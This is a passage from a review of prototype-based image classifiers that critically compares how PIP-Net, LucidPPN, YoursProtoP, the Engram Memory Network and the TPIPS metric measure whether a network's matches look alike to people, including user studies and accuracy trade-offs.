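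The results for the half-trained networks fit the team's hypothesis less well. If class labels caused the gap, a network that had never used them should have the purest prototypes, but learning the labels raised purity by more than 0.3 on both backbones. Before that, the ResNet version's prototypes were less pure than ProtoPNet's. Some of the rise may come from the final layer, which drops prototypes that don't help to separate the classes. Alignment and labels seem to work well together, and neither seems to be enough alone.

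Purity also differs from perceptual similarity. A prototype that matched both a red head and a black head would score 1.0 if its other patches were heads too, despite the difference in colour. Nauta's team also mentions prototypes that respond to "anything bright blue", whose patches may come from wings, tails and heads. Such a prototype has low purity, although viewers would easily see that its patches share a colour.

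Two smaller problems also push the purity figure up. Several of the annotated parts, such as the beak, crown and forehead, lie close together, so a patch on the head has several chances to contain the same part as the other patches. The measure also uses only the ten strongest matches, while a user with a new photograph often gets weaker ones. This second problem is probably minor, because the team still found a purity of 92% on the everyday images when they counted every patch that scored above 0.5.

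The PIP-Net paper concludes from purity and example patches that the model closes the "semantic gap". Low purity is a good warning, because a prototype that matches feet, tails and throats is unlikely to make sense to people unless those parts share a colour or pattern. High purity shows only that the patches come from the same part of the bird.

### A separate branch for colour

LucidPPN is designed to show users whether a patch's colour or its form matched when the patch comes from the right body part. The network has two branches. One receives a greyscale copy of the photograph and scores shape and texture together, while the other receives only colour.

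The greyscale branch is a ConvNeXt that produces a 28 by 28 grid of scores between 0 and 1 for every prototype. The colour branch shrinks the photograph to the same 28 by 28 grid and passes it through six layers that process each cell separately, so a cell's colour score depends only on that cell. This avoids the receptive-field problem for colour, though not for shape and texture.

The network multiplies the two scores at each cell, takes the highest product in the grid as the prototype's score and averages the scores of all the prototypes in a class. If a bird's head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, the product is 0.18. A head that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36, so a match has to be reasonable in both respects to score well. A user can also see from the separate scores that the first head matched in form but not in colour. Because the network multiplies before it takes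 the highest value, the right colour elsewhere in the photograph can't make up for the wrong colour on the head.

Another network, PDiscoNet, divides the training images into parts, and LucidPPN uses these divisions to make each numbered prototype represent the same part in every class. The first prototype might be the head for every species, for example. For each prototype, the display shows five grey patches, a bar of typical colours and five colour patches, with a drawing of a bird to show where the part is.

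This table compares accuracy with PIP-Net's. The last column comes from separate runs, in which the whole network scored within 0.5 points of the figures given here:

| Data set | PIP-Net | LucidPPN | Greyscale branch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 84.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| Cars | 88.2% | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| Dogs | 80.8% | 79.4% | 78.6% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 95.0% | 93.6% |

With the separation, accuracy is lower on birds and dogs and higher on cars and flowers. Colour adds nothing for cars, which makes sense because one car model is sold in many colours. It adds surprisingly little for birds, only 1.4 points in the separate runs, even though Ge and colleagues found colour to be the most important property in CUB. One reason is that training rewards the greyscale branch for being as accurate as possible alone, so colour can only add what that branch misses.

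The greyscale branch also picks up some of what people would call colour. A white head and a black head differ in brightness in a grey photograph, so the branch can tell them apart, and the display will attribute the difference to shape and texture. The colour branch probably has trouble with fine patterns. Each of its cells covers 8 by 8 pixels, so shrinking the image blends fine black and yellow stripes into a dull olive that no viewer would list among the bird's colours.

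In the hue test, LucidPPN's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 71.7%, a drop about a third the size of PIP-Net's. The greyscale branch lost no accuracy because the researchers rotated the hues without changing any pixel's brightness.

### What the LucidPPN user study measured

The researchers recruited 60 people through an online work platform, 30 for each network, and asked each person ten questions about CUB photographs that both networks had labelled correctly. Each question showed the evidence for the network's two most probable species, without scores, and participants had to say which one the network had chosen. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

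The published p-value for this difference is 0.044, from a one-sided test of whether LucidPPN does better. A two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.09. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −1 to 17 points, so the advantage is plausible but uncertain.

The displays differed in more than colour. LucidPPN's always showed four prototypes for a species, while PIP-Net's showed between one and four, about three on average. Only LucidPPN's had the drawing of a bird and the fixed order of parts. People may have done better because they had more evidence in a tidier layout. Showing LucidPPN's display with the colour bars and grey patches removed would have isolated the effect of separating colour.

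The study also didn't test whether a patch looked like its prototype. Because the network's choice was always the correct species, a participant could succeed by picking the bird that looked most like the photograph, whatever the network had compared. The task is fairer than Davoodi and colleagues', in which participants could count class numbers, because these participants had only pictures. But it measures how well the pictures help people choose between two species, which could depend on more than perceived likeness.

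### Letting users split prototypes

*Personalized Interpretability* takes a more direct approach by having people correct a finished network. Its method, YoursProtoP, works on a PIP-Net and deals with prototypes that mix two concepts, such as a bird's head and its wing.

Inspecting hundreds of prototypes by hand would take too long, so software picks out the ones likely to be faulty. It compares the vectors of each prototype's strongest patches and links those that are close together. If the patches form at least two groups in which every member is linked to every other, the software flags the prototype. It then ranks the flagged prototypes by how far apart their groups are.

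A participant looks at the patches of a flagged prototype and, if they seem inconsistent, labels each one as concept A, concept B or something else. The software copies the prototype and its class weights and freezes the rest of the network. It retrains the original to respond to the A patches and the copy to respond to the B patches, using patches from other prototypes to keep both from responding to everything. It then relearns the pair's class weights. The participant looks at the two new sets of patches and judges whether they are more consistent than before.

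The researchers recruited 54 people, 18 for each of three data sets, and gave them the ten prototypes that the software ranked as most inconsistent. The task took six to ten minutes.

| Data set | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Splits judged an improvement | Agreement between participants on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

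This remedy has the best evidence from people, because participants judged the patches themselves. But they judged only the patches within a prototype, not whether a new photograph resembled the prototype it matched, which is where Davoodi and colleagues' workers were most critical. The participants had also just sorted the patches, and the wording of the question encouraged them to say that their sorting had helped. A control group whose prototypes the software split at random would show how much of the 88.3% comes from these two factors.

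The researchers suspect that agreement was low on cats and dogs because many of those prototypes contained more than two concepts, so people had to decide which ones to combine. A split that makes sense to one user may then make little sense to another, and the network would need a different version for each user.

The results also offer a rare check of purity against human judgment. The ten bird prototypes had an average purity of 0.84 before the split, far above ProtoPNet's 0.44, yet participants judged nine of the ten inconsistent. Patches that mostly show the same body part can evidently look inconsistent to people.

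Splitting only ten of the network's almost 500 prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left the network's accuracy at 84.3%. These splits followed the software's own groups, not the participants' labels. On FunnyBirds, a data set of computer-drawn birds, accuracy fell as the researchers split more prototypes.

The main weakness is how the software searches for candidates. It flags a prototype when the prototype's patches are far apart in latent space, so it will not flag one that mixes a head and a wing if the backbone gives them nearly the same vector. Latent and perceptual similarity disagree most in this case, and a user would have to find it by browsing. Even then the split might fail, because the rest of the network is frozen while the two copies are retrained, so the head and wing vectors stay nearly the same.

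### Automatic stand-ins for human judgement

Human ratings are slow to collect, so some researchers use automatic measures instead. Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, designed a whole-image classifier and judged its matches with two such measures, LPIPS and DISTS.

Their network stores 2,000 randomly chosen training images. It converts a new image into a vector and refines it over 24 steps. At each step it blends the vector with a weighted average of the stored images' vectors, giving more weight to those most similar to the current blend. One part of the network predicts the label from the final vector, and another reconstructs the input image. The three stored images with the most weight are the explanation.

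The redrawing is meant to keep visible detail that training on labels alone would discard, but the researchers' own tests suggest that it contributes little. When they removed the term that rewards accurate redrawing, the LPIPS score on small photographs of everyday objects was 0.539 instead of 0.540. However, the earlier training stage also included redrawing and may already have preserved that detail. The terms that spread use across the stored images and limit each explanation to a few of them mattered more, and removing both worsened the score to 0.582.

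LPIPS passes two images through a neural network, compares the activations at several layers and combines the differences into one number, where 0 means no difference. Its designers fitted it to human choices. DISTS is a similar measure of structure and texture. These are the LPIPS scores for the single strongest match, where lower means more alike:

| Data set | ProtoPFormer | Best rival | Engram Memory Network |
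|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 10 classes | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.538 |
| Everyday objects, 100 classes | 0.634 | 0.611 | 0.566 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.306 | 0.233 | 0.170 |
| Skin lesions | 0.540 | 0.469 | 0.350 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.644 |

Kim and Ha report an average improvement of 17.06% over ProtoPFormer, a transformer-based part-prototype network that they treat as the best rival. The published scores reproduce this figure, with LPIPS 18.4% lower and DISTS 15.7% lower on average over the five data sets. The improvement is about 13% when measured against the best rival on each data set, and about 5% on birds alone.

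Some of the rival models also performed poorly. ProtoPNet labelled only 22.4% of the CUB photographs correctly in this comparison, whereas its designers reported about 79%, so most of its displayed matches were probably the wrong species. On skin lesions, ProtoPFormer's accuracy was 66.95% in every run and its matches carried no measurable information about the input, so it had probably given every image the same label. The skin-lesion data set is one of the two that contribute most to the 17.06%. Kim and Ha acknowledge that they trained the rivals with their official recipes and did not adapt them to a common set-up.

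Even a clean comparison couldn't show that people find the matches more alike. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* that LPIPS and DISTS learn from human judgements of low-level distortions. BAPPS, a standard collection that Chang Ortega and colleagues used for their distorted-patch test, has about 484,000 such judgements. Deciding which of two stored birds looks more like a new bird is a different task, since neither is a distorted copy of it.

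LPIPS is also a latent similarity because it compares a network's activations, and Feather and colleagues' metamers showed that two images can have nearly the same activations in a network without looking alike. LPIPS should be a better guide than an ordinary classifier's last layer because it uses early layers and human similarity judgments. But if LPIPS and the network under test miss the same differences between images, they will agree and both be wrong.

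Wang and colleagues measured how often such a metric agrees with people when the images are less closely related. They showed people three images and asked for the odd one out with respect to a named aspect, such as the background. LPIPS chose the same image as a randomly selected person 46.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for chance and 67.5% for two people. The test disadvantages LPIPS, which can't take the aspect into account. Kim and Ha's use of LPIPS has the same limitation, though, because a person looking at a match also has some aspect in mind.

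The scores don't show how large a difference must be for people to notice it. On CUB, the difference between 0.644 and 0.677 might be obvious or invisible. Comparing whole images also counts similarities that are unrelated to the label. In one published example, all three retrieved photographs show birds clinging upright to a tree trunk, like the bird in the new photograph. LPIPS may well pick up this real visual likeness, but pose is a poor basis for identifying a species.

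Kim and Ha also report a test that doesn't depend on another network. They trained on 20 broad groups of objects and checked whether the retrieved image belonged to the same hidden subgroup, for example an oak for an oak rather than any tree. The Engram Memory Network succeeded 39.9% of the time and ProtoPFormer 19.5%. Kim and Ha put chance at 1%, but each group has five subgroups, so a network that finds the right group and picks at random within it would score 20%. ProtoPFormer did no better than that, and the Engram Memory Network did about twice as well. This is better evidence than the 17.06%, since people had sorted the images into the subgroups.

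Kim and Ha agree that human judgements would be the ideal evaluation but cite practical constraints. These constraints aren't severe. *ProDG* (2026), which presents generated pictures as prototypes, asked unpaid volunteers to rate the visual similarity of a prototype and an image from 1 to 5, with three examples from ImageNet and three from CUB. A few hundred such ratings of the Engram Memory Network's matches would show whether LPIPS ranks the matches as people do. If it did, researchers could use LPIPS for the remaining matches.

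### Similarity by named aspect

Wang and colleagues also built TPIPS, a metric that takes two images and a phrase, such as "colour" or "pose", and returns the images' similarity in that respect.

TPIPS started from an existing model that handles both images and text, and the researchers trained it on about a million human judgements. Image generators produced around 24,000 sets of three related pictures, and language models proposed aspects in which the pictures differed. Five people then chose the odd one out for each aspect, and the researchers dropped an aspect if at least three of them answered "can't tell". Training rewarded the model for giving a high similarity to the two pictures that people left together.

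On new pictures of the same kind, TPIPS agreed with people about 64.7% of the time, close to the 67.5% rate at which people agree with each other. The best general-purpose model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 58.4%. On the output of 17 image-processing programs not used in its training, TPIPS fell ten percentage points short of human agreement.

In a case-based model, importance scores estimate which properties of a match the network's score depends on, and TPIPS could estimate which properties make the two patches look alike to people. A large difference between these estimates would be a warning that viewers may misread the match. For example, matches to the prototype with webbed feet depended mainly on hue. If TPIPS gave a match to another web-footed bird a high similarity for shape and a low one for colour, most viewers would probably conclude that the network had matched the shape.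 The software could then display a note that the match depended mainly on hue.

Showing the TPIPS scores alone would be a mistake, because a label such as "similar in shape" beside a match would look like the network's reason for the match, even though the network had not calculated shape similarity. Elhadri and colleagues raise the same objection to captions written by vision-language models, which describe what the captioning model detects in a patch and may have nothing to do with how the classifier used it.

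The alternative is to put the metric inside the classifier, so that it searches for neighbours using human-like similarity in a chosen respect. Wang and colleagues demonstrate the metric by retrieving images by aspect from a collection of 1.7 million, combining aspects from two images in one search and comparing the output of image generators, but they do not demonstrate it in a case-based classifier. They also suggest that it could help researchers characterise the features inside neural networks. Elhadri and colleagues still list human-aligned similarity metrics as a direction for future work.

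TPIPS takes far more computation than LPIPS, and its fast version needs a separate index of the stored images for each aspect. It also doesn't fully isolate an aspect. When set to compare images by the number of objects, it rated a picture of two ducks as more similar to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things. Its training pictures are polished, generated scenes, which may prepare it poorly for small patches of plumage.

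### Accuracy and features people don't use

Making a network's similarity closer to human perception can remove information the network needs. For example, a similarity measure fitted to laypeople's ratings would place the heads of the clay-colored sparrow and the Brewer's sparrow close together, although the classifier has to distinguish the two species.

Elhadri and colleagues report that human feedback on prototypes can lower accuracy when the feedback is misleading or when the features a network has learned don't match people's intuition. In one of the systems they review, a model trained on people's preferences selects and reweights the prototypes and guides further training. If people prefer prototypes that clearly show a bird's head to ones that show a faint difference in the wing feathers, such a system will favour heads, whether or not they distinguish the species.

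The accuracy figures suggest that how much accuracy a remedy loses depends on what information it sets aside. LucidPPN lost no accuracy on cars by handling colour separately, because colour is irrelevant there. Random JPEG compression also reduced accuracy very little, because the artefacts it taught the network to ignore had no connection with the birds. In Kim and Ha's network, dropping the term that limits each explanation to a few images raised accuracy on the ten classes of everyday objects from 96.7% to 97.4%, but made the matches slightly less alike by LPIPS. On CUB, their network was about five points less accurate than ProtoViT but had a better LPIPS score.

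These comparisons use purity or LPIPS as a stand-in for perceived likeness, so they can't show how much accuracy a model loses for a given gain in perceived likeness. To find out, researchers would have to train the same network several times, varying how strongly the training favours human similarity, and ask people to rate the matches from each version.

Agreement with human perception doesn't guarantee a useful feature either. Elhadri and colleagues show a PIP-Net that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, and one of its prototypes for benign lesions consists of coloured patches that appear only in photographs of benign lesions. Anyone would agree that these patches look alike, so the matches would pass every test of likeness described here, but a doctor should still reject them as evidence. In this case, the likeness helps the doctor recognise the mistake.

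The harder case is when the network uses a real sign of disease that people can't see in the image. If engineers make the network ignore it so that the matches look right, the network will miss patients it would otherwise have found. If they keep it, doctors will see matches they can't confirm by eye, and they will need other evidence, such as results from past patients, to decide whether to trust them.
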